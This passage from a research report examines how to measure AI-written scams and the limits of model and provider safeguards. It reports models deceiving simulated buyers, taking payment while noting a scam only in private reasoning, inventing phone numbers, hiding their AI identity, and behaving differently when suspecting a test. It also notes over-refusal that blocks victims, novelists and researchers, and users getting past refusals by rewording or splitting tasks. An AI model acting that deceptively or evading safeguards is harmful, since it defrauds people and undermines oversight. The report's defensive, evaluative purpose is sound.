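true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

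Suppose a detector flags 12% of a set of scam emails and catches 80% of AI-written ones. If it wrongly flags 2% of human-written emails, the true share of AI-written emails is (12 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 12.8%. If it wrongly flags 8%, the true share is (12 − 8) ÷ (80 − 8), or 5.6%. The six-point change in the false positive rate more than halves the answer, even though the same number of emails were flagged. At a false positive rate of 12%, the result would be no evidence of AI text, because the detector would flag 12% of the emails even if humans had written them all.

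Researchers need to know a detector's false positive rate on the kind of text they are studying. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on YouTube and Reddit comments about American politics from 2019. LLMs were not yet in general use then, so nearly everything the detectors flagged was a mistake. On the subreddit BlackPeopleTwitter, RADAR flagged 72.9% of the comments. RAIDAR flagged 8.7%, even though the researchers had tuned it to a false positive rate of only 1% on its original test data.

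They also ran the detectors on comments from 2024. The table applies the correction to their results for the subreddit r/Democrat, using each detector's 2019 rate as its false positive rate and assuming each catches 80% of AI text.

| Detector | Flagged in 2019 | Flagged in 2024 | Implied AI share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.5% | 72.2% | 55% |
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 23.3% | 9% |
| Ghostbusters | 13.3% | 15.3% | 3% |
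| Binoculars | 15.2% | 15.1% | About zero |

These four estimates range from zero to more than half for the same forum in the same year. RADAR's 55% is especially unreliable. Its true and false positive rates are so close in this example that the correction divides by a small number, which magnifies every error. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 25% to 86%. The detectors' results also differ on where AI use grew. On r/Republicans, RAIDAR's rate doubled while RADAR's hardly changed.

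The 2019 comments and the emails from before November 2022 give researchers thousands of human-written texts without their having to check who wrote each one. Later collections are less reliable. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* notes that some of its real phishing emails from 2023 onwards may already have involved AI. If researchers treat these as human-written, they count correct detections as false positives and subtract too much when they correct the prevalence estimate.

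Old texts also become less suitable for testing detectors over time, because new scams cover different subjects and people's writing changes. A detector with a 2% false positive rate on emails from 2022 might have a higher rate on human-written emails from 2026, especially if scammers have started to copy the formal style of chatbots.

The true positive rate is also uncertain, because researchers usually measure it on text they generated themselves, and criminals may use other models and instructions. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested detectors on AI text in the style of social media posts. The best type of detector was up to 99% accurate on text from ordinary models, but did significantly worse when the models had received extra training on human posts. If a detector's actual true positive rate is 40% instead of 80%, the true share in the example with 2% false positives is 26.3% instead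 of 12.8%.

### Estimating the share without judging single messages

Researchers can estimate how much of a collection AI wrote without deciding who wrote each message. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this, tested on peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers.

LLMs use some words much more often than people do. In reviews for one AI conference after ChatGPT's release, "meticulous" became about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence and "commendable" about 10 times. People also use these words, so finding one in a review doesn't show that AI wrote it, but a sudden rise across thousands of reviews is hard to explain without AI.

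Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a new collection, AI wrote about 20% of the collection, because (3 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1) is 0.2. This is the same correction as before, with the word as a very poor detector whose error rates are well known.

The full method combines the evidence from all the non-technical adjectives. The researchers took reviews from before ChatGPT and measured how many sentences contained each adjective. They then gave an LLM the same instructions that human reviewers receive, had it write reviews, and measured those in the same way. From these rates they could calculate how probable any sentence's mix of adjectives was if a person had written it, P(x), and if an LLM had, Q(x). Finally, they looked for the AI share, α, that made the whole collection most probable, which is the value that maximises

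L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every sentence x. When they tested the method on mixtures with a known AI share, its errors were less than a third as large as those of existing detectors. They estimated that an LLM had written or substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences in one conference's reviews and 16.9% in another's. They found no significant sign of this in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals, which is reassuring, because a method that found AI everywhere would be less believable.

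*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 687,241 complaints that American consumers had sent to a financial regulator. The estimated share of LLM-assisted text was 1.5% before ChatGPT was released, which gives the method's false positive rate. The share reached 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% in August 2024. For corporate press releases on one major service, it was about 24%.

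At 14%, BEC fraudsters were apparently using LLMs about as much in April 2025 as people complaining about their banks had been eight months earlier. The methods differ, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that 14% is roughly what you would expect if criminals picked up the same writing tools as everyone else. The 51% for spam is much harder to explain that way.

The complaints figure grew very little in its last year, possibly because everyone who wanted to use an LLM was already doing so. Liang and colleagues point out that newer models' writing may also have become harder to distinguish from people's. Hao and colleagues' estimates could level off for this second reason even if spammers used AI more every month.

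The method would be harder to apply to scams than to peer reviews. Researchers could give an LLM the same instructions that reviewers received, but they don't know what scammers typed or which model they used. Chat messages also contain few adjectives, and the vocabulary of romance scams is much less standard than that of reviews. Researchers would probably need separate reference texts for each type of scam and each language, and would have to replace them whenever scammers changed models.

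### Why hate speech is harder to measure

Shen, Becker, Su and their colleagues didn't estimate how much online hate is AI-written. Dutta and colleagues' audit gives several reasons to distrust an estimate made by running an AI-text detector on hateful posts.

Many hateful posts are short, and Dutta and colleagues found that detectors made even more false positives on tweets and other short texts. They therefore left out comments of 50 tokens or fewer, which would exclude a typical insult. The error rates above come from longer comments, which are easier to classify.

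False positives can also be more common in posts that mention identity groups. RAIDAR flagged 13.9% of the 2019 comments on CNN's YouTube videos as AI-written, but 21.2% of those about LGBTQ+ people. If a researcher applied the 13.9% false positive rate to a set of entirely human comments about LGBTQ+ people, and the true positive rate was 80%, the corrected estimate would be that AI wrote 11% of them. To avoid this error, researchers have to measure false positives on human-written hateful posts about the same groups, from the same platform.

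The people most likely to automate a hate campaign may also be especially hard to detect. Yannic Kilcher trained the model behind his 4chan bots on posts from that board, and *When Detection Fails* found that this type of training made detectors fail.

Even with a perfect detector of AI-written text, the measured share of hate speech written by AI would depend on how hate speech is defined. A count limited to slurs, for example, would leave out polite arguments for excluding a group.

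Platforms could learn more from account activity than from the text of posts. A social network can see whether an account posts around the clock, publishes long replies within seconds or connects through software. These signs would identify automation, but automated accounts can copy human-written posts, and people can paste in AI text by hand. An estimate of AI-written posts would therefore need evidence from both the accounts and the text.

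### What AI companies could count

AI companies can tell which texts their models wrote because they have records of the conversations. A company could take a random sample of its conversations, have people or software label the requests for help with scams or hate speech, and publish the rate with its margin of error.

Scam requests are probably rare, which makes a simple random sample inefficient. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a scam, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 10,890, of which 900 would involve scams. By reading a few hundred of the flagged conversations, staff could estimate that about 8% of the flags were correct. The other 100 scams would be scattered among 989,110 unflagged conversations, so staff would have to read nearly 10,000 of those, on average, to find one. The classifier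 could miss far more than 100 without the company ever noticing, since many scammers ask only for a translation or a friendly reply.

Sampling whole accounts would make such scammers easier to spot and would stop one busy customer from dominating the result. But a company can sample only its own users, and the criminals it bans may move to a competitor or an open-weight model, so a falling rate at one company could mean either that its safeguards work or that scammers have left.

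Outsiders could estimate the rate of scam or hateful requests from public chat collections such as WildChat, which contains conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers record them. Anyone could check the result, which isn't possible with a company's private logs. But the users aren't typical, so the rate could be too low or too high. A careful criminal would avoid a service that publishes conversations, while free access might attract people who wanted to test what they could get away with. The rate would also cover only requests, not anything people sent.

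AI companies mostly publish selected notable cases, which Anthropic says "aren't typical misuse". Estimates based on these cases can be badly distorted. Suppose a company finds 1,000 scam operations, of which 990 use its model only for translation and 10 run without a person. If it writes about six operations and includes four automated ones because they are more interesting, two-thirds of the published cases will be automated, compared with 1% of those it found.

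A larger number of cases doesn't make a sample representative. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger set of accounts banned in that period because those 832 had enough detail to match their activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

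The sample is good evidence of what these 832 users did. Of them, 560, or 67%, worked on malware, while only 54 used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. The sample can also support comparisons within the group, such as that those 54 had higher risk scores than the rest. It can't show what share of Claude's users are criminals or what share of criminals use Claude, because it doesn't include the total number of either. It also excludes accounts that Anthropic banned only for scams or hate speech.

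Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Hackers might prefer it, but the requirement for detail may also have raised that share, since a programming agent probably leaves a more detailed record than a short chat.

Guru and colleagues also report that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They present this as part of growth in the number of people using AI for hacking, but a rising share of a chosen sample doesn't show that the total is growing. Anthropic could have banned fewer low-risk users or become better at finding dangerous ones, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed.

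### What victims report

Official complaints cover crimes that reached a real person, including those that used open-weight models. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints related to AI (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the $20.9 billion reported). The table gives the figures for the crimes most relevant to AI text. Its percentages are shares of all complaints and losses for each type of crime.

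| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints | AI-related losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Non-payment and non-delivery | 609 | 1.1% | $3.7 million | 0.7% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
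| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

These shares are approximate because the FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, and its breakdown of all complaints is also incomplete.

The bigger problem is that the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This includes complaints about cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities as well as text. It could also include a complaint from someone who lost money on a fake trading platform advertised as using AI, even if people wrote every message. Such complaints might partly explain why investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses.

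The figures must also leave out many crimes that did involve AI, because victims rarely have a way to know. A fake video may have noticeable flaws. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the speaker's lips don't match the sound, or a cough is audible but not visible. Text offers few such clues. A scammer might accidentally paste in a chatbot's refusal or its offer to make the message friendlier, or might reply impossibly fast. The police might also find the scammer's chat history later. Without such evidence, victims can only guess, and nearly all the suspicious volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment guessed wrong.

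Business email compromise shows how often victims may fail to notice that AI was used. Hao and colleagues estimated that LLMs wrote at least 14% of these emails in April 2025, but only 0.5% of the complaints the FBI received about this crime in 2025 mentioned AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most fraudulent emails never lead to a complaint and AI-written ones might be less likely to succeed. But the simplest explanation for most of the 26-fold difference is that victims didn't know AI had written the emails.

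The FBI likewise writes that the gap between AI-related investment losses and total investment losses of more than $8 billion shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the gap would also exist if people had run most of those scams without AI.

The average loss was about $39,900 in AI-related complaints and $20,700 overall, mostly because investment fraud, which is very costly, makes up a larger part of the AI-related group. Among investment complaints alone, the average was about $145,000 with AI and $119,000 overall. People who have lost more may also write longer complaints, with more chances to mention AI, so the higher average doesn't by itself show that AI makes scams more expensive for victims.

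Many victims never report scams. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America used FBI data to estimate the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both estimates are about seven times the reported losses. Multiplying by seven may correct for unreported scams, but not for scams that victims report without knowing that AI wrote them.

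The FBI's figures can't yet show a trend, because its previous annual statistics didn't include the AI category. An increase in the 2026 figures could come from more AI scams or just from more people blaming AI. A survey of randomly chosen people wouldn't depend on victims reporting scams, but asking them whether AI was involved would still rely on their guesses, so researchers would learn more by asking for the messages they received.

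### Decoys, interviews and forums

A decoy account is a fake profile or phone number that researchers set up so that scammers will contact it. Its main advantage for measurement is that researchers get the whole conversation, including scams that would have failed, which almost never appear in complaints. Researchers can also see how long each reply took and whether the writer remembers what the decoy said last week. Long replies that always arrive within seconds would suggest software, but slow replies don't rule it out, because software can add delays.

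Decoys attract an unrepresentative set of scammers. Operators in scam compounds drop people who seem poor or rarely answer, so the results depend on the job, age and bank balance that researchers invent for the decoy. A decoy on a dating app also can't be used to measure marketplace fraud. Researchers still have to decide whether AI wrote the messages they collect, and text detection is uncertain.

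Interviews can help establish whether AI wrote a message when the text alone can't, because the sender knows how they wrote it. Insiders reported daily use of ChatGPT to Gressel and colleagues, but that doesn't mean AI wrote most of the messages from their compounds. If an operator used it to polish one message in ten, the share of messages written with AI would be 10%. Researchers could estimate this share more accurately by asking former workers to mark which messages in saved conversations they had typed, translated or pasted.

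Forums are better for working out when something changed, because researchers can search years of old posts to see when criminals began to discuss a tool, what it cost and whether customers complained. But a count of mentions, like the one in *All the Pieces Matter!*, measures what criminals talk about, which may be very different from what they use.

### A study that could give a usable answer

A useful study would combine several of these sources to estimate a specific quantity, such as the share of scam conversations with American adults in which an LLM writes most of the scammer's words.

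Researchers could ask 10,000 randomly chosen adults to forward every message they receive from a stranger for three months. Most people don't answer scams, so the researchers would use decoy numbers to reply to a random selection of the senders and keep each conversation going for as long as the scammer did. The denominator would be scam conversations in which the scammer sent at least 20 messages, because shorter ones contain too little text to analyse. The estimate would therefore not cover scams that end after a few messages. Counting conversations rather than messages would also keep a scammer who sends huge numbers of reworded openings from dominating the result.

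If the true share of AI-written conversations were around 15%, estimating it to within three percentage points would take about 830 independent conversations, using a detector with an 80% true positive rate and a 2% false positive rate. Conversations run by the same gang are not independent, since they may use the same scripts and software. Aiming for 2,500 conversations would allow for that.

AI companies would then search their own logs for the scammers' messages, under rules that protected other users. A match would prove that a company's model had produced the text, so the share of messages with a match would be a minimum estimate of the share written by AI. The matched messages would also allow researchers to measure the true positive rate on real AI-written scams instead of invented ones. Text from open-weight models would not match any logs, so researchers would have to generate some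 test conversations with those models.

The team would also need about 750 conversations known to have been written by people, enough to measure a false positive rate of around 2% to within one percentage point. Some could come from before November 2022, and former scam workers could identify newer ones that they had typed without AI help. The word-based method of Liang and colleagues would give a second estimate from the same conversations. If the two estimates differed widely, neither would be safe to use.

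An ethics board would have to consider the scammers as well as the public, because a trafficked worker who spends weeks on a decoy may be punished for bringing in no money. Researchers could reduce this risk by limiting the length of each conversation, but they would then learn less about the later stages of the scam.

A version for hate speech would start with a random sample of public posts, and several annotators would decide which were hateful. Weighting each post by the number of people who saw it would be better than counting posts equally, since even many unread posts do less harm than one that reaches its target. The platform would have to provide the view counts and account records, and the human-written comparison texts would have to be hateful posts about the same groups.

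The main risk in either version is a wrong false positive rate. Scammers who type every word themselves may now write more like chatbots than scammers did in 2022, whether because they learned from AI-written scripts or because everyone's style has changed. If the team measured a false positive rate of 2% but the real rate was 8%, it would report a prevalence of 12.8% when the true figure was 5.6%. A sample ten times as large would narrow the margin of error without correcting this mistake. Any extra money should therefore go towards finding recent conversations that people are known to have written before it goes towards a larger panel.

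## Safeguards inside the model and at its provider

An AI company can try to stop scams on its own service by training its model to refuse certain requests, restricting who may use it, and reading conversations while a scam is still under way. Tests suggest that these safeguards work fairly well when someone openly asks for help with a crime, but much less well when a request for the same help looks like ordinary conversation.

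### From written rules to closed accounts

A provider's usage rules list what customers may not do with its models. The company can close an account that breaks them, but the rules can't block anything on their own. Some providers also refuse to serve certain countries, although people can get round this. Anthropic describes a Russian group that reached Claude by routing its traffic through rented servers.

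Refusal training teaches a model to follow some of the rules, and it works best on requests that are obviously harmful. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building phishing pages and spyware. It refused less consistently when the user split the work into small tasks across separate sessions. Users can also easily reword a refused request and try again. One user, whom Anthropic linked to China's security services, did this and received advice that named ten private citizens to target.

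A moderation classifier checks the user's message or the model's answer separately, so it may catch wording that gets round the model's training. After studying the 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse, Anthropic updated its classifiers and expanded its use of probes. Probes typically look for warning signs in a model's internal activity instead of its text.

Account-level detection combines many weak signs, so it can flag likely scammers even when none of their messages looks harmful. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, and compliments to strangers appear in 60% of scammers' messages and 5% of other people's. Seeing one compliment raises the probability of a scam to about 0.12%. If 90% of scam accounts send the same life story to dozens of people, while one in 1,000 other accounts does, that habit alone raises the probability to about 8%. If 80% of scam accounts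 and 2% of others also translate between the same two languages all day, and the two habits are unrelated within each group, an account with both has about a 78% probability of being a scammer's.

Investigators can then look for other accounts that use the same internet infrastructure. This is harder when criminals split their work across several accounts or use someone else's. The Iranian user had free accounts under 16 one-person organisations. In another of Anthropic's cases, data thieves stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other targets, so the activity would have appeared under the victim's name.

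This kind of detection also tends to come late, because evidence takes time to accumulate. The Chinese dating-app studio's personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people in the two weeks Anthropic examined.

### When every sentence is innocent

A classifier can detect bomb-making instructions in a text, but it can't check whether the table a seller advertises exists or whether a friendly stranger is sincere.

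Gressel and colleagues tested three moderation tools on this problem. They couldn't ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues covering the Hook and Line stages. Each dialogue lasted seven simulated days, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers also generated other scams and ordinary chats for comparison, and counted a dialogue as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it.

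| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues read the flagged romance-baiting messages and found that every flag was a mistake, so they put the true detection rate at zero. In one case, a tool had classed affectionate teasing about being awkward as harassment. A week-long dialogue contains hundreds of messages, so a tool that wrongly flags fewer than one message in 1,000 could still flag almost a fifth of the dialogues.

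The tools from OpenAI and Google screen for abuse, including hate speech, and they missed the other scams too. Llama Guard's result is more informative because it flagged nearly all the tax scams, which used threats and urgency, but none of the friendly chats. All three tools checked one message at a time, so a system that checks whole conversations might do better.

Gressel and colleagues recommend building such systems to look for patterns like fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money. But in the compounds, senior staff take over before the victim pays, so the provider may never see the most suspicious part of the conversation. The best remaining clue would be the gradual talk of investing during the Line.

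Another possible safeguard is for models to admit that they are AI when someone asks. The researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five questions, 20 times each. The questions ranged from asking whether it was a bot to appealing to it on the grounds that deceiving people was unethical. None admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. All three models are now old, but the dating-app studio gave Claude a similar instruction in 2026, and Claude almost never refused.

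The researchers also suggest that users give their partner a task that people do better than LLMs, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. Those tasks will stop working as models improve, and a scam worker who uses a chatbot only for writing could solve the puzzle without it.

### Ten models sell the same patio furniture

In November 2026, Squire tested whether ten current models would run the "free item, pay delivery" scam. The models received plain-language instructions with no jailbreak and no mention of a scam. Each model played the seller in 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers, for 1,200 conversations across the ten models. The same model also played the buyer.

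All four buyers wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery. The "credulous" buyer only needed to know where to send the money. The "progressive" one also wanted a delivery date and terms that didn't keep changing. The "cautious" buyer disliked paying in advance but would do so with some reassurance, such as being allowed to pay half on delivery. The "guarded" buyer wouldn't pay a stranger without a full name, phone number or other sign of a real person who could be found again.

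The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61%. Squire counted a conversation as "played" unless the seller stopped selling, either to refuse the task or to warn the buyer. Buyers paid in 73% of the played conversations, typically by the third turn.

| Seller | Refused | Warned buyer | Took advance payment | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left or no result | Paid, as a share of those played | Recognised the scam and took payment |
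|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 4 | 99 | 4 | 4 | 93% | 29 |
| Muse Spark | 0 | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 0 | 104 | 2 | 13 | 87% | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 | 85% | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 | 77% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 | 75% | Unknown |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 | 74% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 | 65% | 65 |
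| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 4 | 25 | 88 | 0 | 22% | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None played | None |

Grok refused all 120 times, usually in its first message. Opus rarely refused, but in 88 conversations it agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, so the scammer got nothing. In half of those, it openly dropped the script and offered to play an honest seller instead. Kimi mostly followed its instructions, and buyers paid in 93% of its conversations.

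The first three types of buyer paid in 87% to 92% of played conversations, compared with 21% for the guarded buyer. Sonnet, GPT and Opus nearly always offered the guarded buyer payment on delivery. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM often invented an identity instead. Kimi gave the guarded buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid every time. The simulated buyer had no telephone to check the number with. A real person could have called, and all the invented numbers were in a range reserved for fiction.

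### Recognising a scam and taking the money

In 472 conversations, the seller identified the situation as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. It then refused or warned the buyer in 194 of them, agreed to payment on delivery in 136, and took the money anyway in 133. In 130 of those 133, it mentioned the possible scam only in its private reasoning.

In one conversation, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver. In another, DeepSeek decided it was only role-playing. Opus described its offer to take half the fee in advance as a way to protect the buyer. Squire concludes that the models judged their own honesty when they should have considered what the buyer could lose.

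The seller's instructions never mentioned that the furniture wouldn't arrive. A model could therefore have treated the seller as genuine, with unusual payment terms, so the 133 cases are weaker evidence that models will steal when the instructions make the theft clear. But a real scammer can leave out the same fact, so the results do show how little a scammer needs to hide to get a model's help. The missing fact is less of an excuse for the invented phone numbers, which would be false even if the furniture were real.

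The number of such cases is also a poor way to rank models. Buyers paid Nemotron and Qwen in 181 conversations, but none of these counted because neither model identified the scam in its readable reasoning. OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning, so nobody can tell how many of GPT's 90 payments should count. Recognition did help overall. Buyers paid in 48% of played conversations where the seller had recognised the scam, compared with 85% where its readable reasoning showed no sign of recognition.

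### Why refusal rates mislead

Kimi refused nine times and Opus three times, so a test that counted only refusals would rate Kimi as safer, but buyers paid Kimi in 99 conversations and Opus in 25. Muse never refused by Squire's definition, but it stopped selling to warn the buyer in 55 conversations, which might help a real victim more than a refusal addressed to the scammer. Squire proposes that tests measure what happens to the other person's money.

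That measure also has weaknesses. Sonnet and GPT took advance payment from most of the easier buyers and gave way only when the guarded buyer held out. They may have been protecting the buyer or just bargaining as an agreeable seller would. The buyer also learned nothing about the danger, and a scammer who saw the model giving way could switch to another model. A fuller test would record any payment, any warning and whether the scam could continue.

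The payment rates are weak evidence about real people. The buyers knew they were in a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative. Each model played both buyer and seller, so a model that is suspicious as a buyer can look safer as a seller. Muse's buyers sometimes dismissed its safety warnings as prompt injection, text planted to make a model abandon its instructions. A human buyer would be unlikely to make that mistake.

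Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Squire found signs of suspicion in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, mostly from Opus and Kimi. Opus sometimes noticed that a payment address used a domain reserved for examples. The automated outcome labels seem sound, since a human coder who didn't know which model was playing agreed with 92% of them in a sample of 100. But the test covered only one scam, in English, at one price.

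### When someone asks for help with fraud

Mai and colleagues studied more direct requests, in which a would-be criminal asks a model for advice and materials. For each version of a romance scam, identity theft or impersonation of a chief executive, they wrote 12 fixed requests, two for each of six stages from planning to scaling up. They wrote each set in two ways, one stating the criminal purpose and the other seeking the same information under a harmless pretext, such as preparing a security presentation.

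The researchers collected 20,088 answers from 14 models and had GPT-4.1 grade them on two six-point scales. The first measured how usable the material was, with 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information and 4 for something ready to use. 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. The second measured how much an answer added to an ordinary web search, and 67.5% scored 1 or 2, so about a third of the answers would have saved the user some research.

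A harmless pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points for usable material and 1.20 points for information. The simple jailbreaks tested made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the models gave relatively little extra help with fraud unless a user worked hard to get round the safeguards, though they expect more sophisticated jailbreaks to work better.

The result is reassuring about beginners who want a chatbot to teach them fraud. It is less relevant to scam compounds, which already have playbooks and mainly use ChatGPT to translate and write replies. The test did not include conversations with victims. It compared the models' answers with experts' judgement of what a web search would find, not with actual searches. The models tested, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available.

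*FraudBench* (Wei and colleagues, 2026), a legal evaluation of AI deception, is closer to Squire's question because it tests whether models themselves tend to act fraudulently. Squire describes its scenarios as single exchanges with a user, scored on the model's response and not on what happens to a victim. This format makes it easier to cover many situations, but it can't show how a model reacts when a buyer keeps objecting, which is when Sonnet and GPT changed their behavior.

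To refuse the right requests, a model also has to distinguish manipulators from possible victims. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, wrote 110 requests about relationships, half as people trying to manipulate someone and half as possible victims. They tested an agent running on Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model. According to an automated judge, the agent gave harmful help in response to 69% of the manipulators' requests and 2% of the victims'. A general instruction to behave safely reduced the rate for manipulators only to 60%.

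The researchers then added a gate that checks each answer after the model writes it. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for harmful assistance and for tactics such as isolating someone or hiding an identity. If an answer to a manipulator scored too high, the gate replaced it with a refusal and advice about healthy communication. Harmful answers fell to zero, both in the main test and in 40 longer scenarios, where the agent had helped 30% of the manipulators without the gate.

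That zero is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the scores that triggered the gate and judged the results, so the gate had already removed answers it would have rated harmful. GPT-5.4, used as an independent judge, also rated no answers harmful, which is better evidence. But human annotators often disagreed about what was harmful, with agreement of only 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

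### Does the wording of the request explain the difference?

*Cheap Date?* describes the safety features of leading models as robust against romance scams. But Claude 3.7 kept up friendships for a week in the WhatsApp experiment, and GPT and Sonnet took advance payment in most of Squire's conversations. One explanation is that some tasks are more obviously fraudulent than others. An agent in *Cheap Date?* had to ask someone it had courted for a bank transfer to complete the scam. A delivery fee looks normal, and the agent in the WhatsApp experiment only asked people to install an app.

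The test by Mai and colleagues is the best check on this idea, because they changed the stated purpose while asking for the same information. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 for usable material when the request was openly criminal and 2.03 when it had a harmless pretext. Openness clearly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the choice of model affected usable material more than the framing did, and affected information about as much. Framing also made less difference for romance scams than for identity theft, where many of the requests were technical.

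Squire's results also show how much the model matters. All ten models received the same instructions, but Grok always refused and Kimi nearly always sold. Even Sonnet and Opus, from the same company, behaved very differently from each other.

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. If a model courted the target but then declined to ask for money, *Cheap Date?* would count that as a failed scam. In a scam compound, the same model would have done most of the work that syndicates give to junior staff, and a person could then ask for the money. The robustness of leading models is therefore good evidence that they won't carry out a romance scam without human help, but weak evidence that they won't help with the Line.

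### The open-weight objection

A safeguard at OpenAI or Anthropic can't stop a scammer who runs an open-weight model privately. All the completed scams in *Cheap Date?* came from open-weight models, and Francis and colleagues call this the "open-source loophole". Squire saw no safety behaviour from the open-weight models Qwen, GLM, Nemotron and DeepSeek, and only occasional refusals and warnings from Kimi, which is also open-weight.

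Mai and colleagues tested two "uncensored" open-weight models and found ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of their answers, about four times the rate for all models together. Some traces of safety training remained. In response to a request for invented backstories for dating profiles, one model's answer advised the user to be authentic and honest but still scored 4.

Closing an account may not stop a product already built with it. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to help build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on a local model, so the ban didn't affect it. A scammer could similarly use a leading model to write the software and a local one to generate the conversations.

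Provider safeguards can still be useful because criminals use the big commercial services. All 34 scam insiders who were asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily, which gives OpenAI a chance to find them. But scammers have little reason to leave a service that rarely hinders them, and stricter checks might drive more of them to open-weight models.

Scammers who can't run a suitable model themselves would have to rent one from a hosting company, which could check accounts much as OpenAI does. Squire reached all ten models through one intermediary, OpenRouter, and all 1,200 conversations ran to the end, so nobody cut off the account. The test was small, and a real scam operation would give a host far more to notice.

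Makers of open-weight models can also train them to protect people by default, which should stop some careless or casual users. A determined scammer can remove that training and would have no reason to install the gate that Tan and colleagues designed.

The objection is especially strong for scam text because a medium-sized model can already write it well enough, so refusals by the best models matter less. Provider safeguards can still stop beginners and catch large operations that stay on commercial services, but they can't prevent a well-organised syndicate from getting persuasive text.

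### Who else gets refused

In the test by Mai and colleagues, models gave more help when the pretext was educational, creative or research-related. A bank employee preparing fraud training, a novelist writing a con artist and a criminal pretending to be either could all type the same request. A model that refused the criminal would also have to refuse the other two, unless it had more information about the user.

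OpenAI's models refused to play the scammer in the simulated conversations by Yuan and colleagues, which left a gap in that study. If every model refused, researchers couldn't use such simulations to study scam tactics, and educators couldn't use them to teach people about scams.

Safeguards can also keep victims from getting help. In 20 of the longer scenarios by Tan and colleagues, the user was a possible victim. Half of the agent's original answers in these scenarios included a refusal, although some may also have given useful advice. The researchers also tested the gate without indicating which users were manipulators. It then blocked an answer to someone who had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to claim that nobody else understood them. The answer correctly explained the tactic, but the gate classified the explanation as an attempt to use it.

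Grok's refusals would also have stopped an honest seller who charges for delivery. Opus's usual solution, payment on delivery, would do that seller little harm but would remove the scammer's profit. Models could look for similar compromises in other sales, but no such compromise exists for a fake romance, because the relationship itself is the deception.

For romance scams, detecting scammers from their account activity may be fairer than stricter refusals, because a scammer sends love letters to dozens of strangers who reply, while a novelist puts them in a manuscript. A provider that checked for this difference could avoid restricting most writers. However, it would have to monitor private conversations, including those of lonely people who knowingly talk to a companion chatbot.

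## Safeguards outside the model: filters, platforms, banks and law

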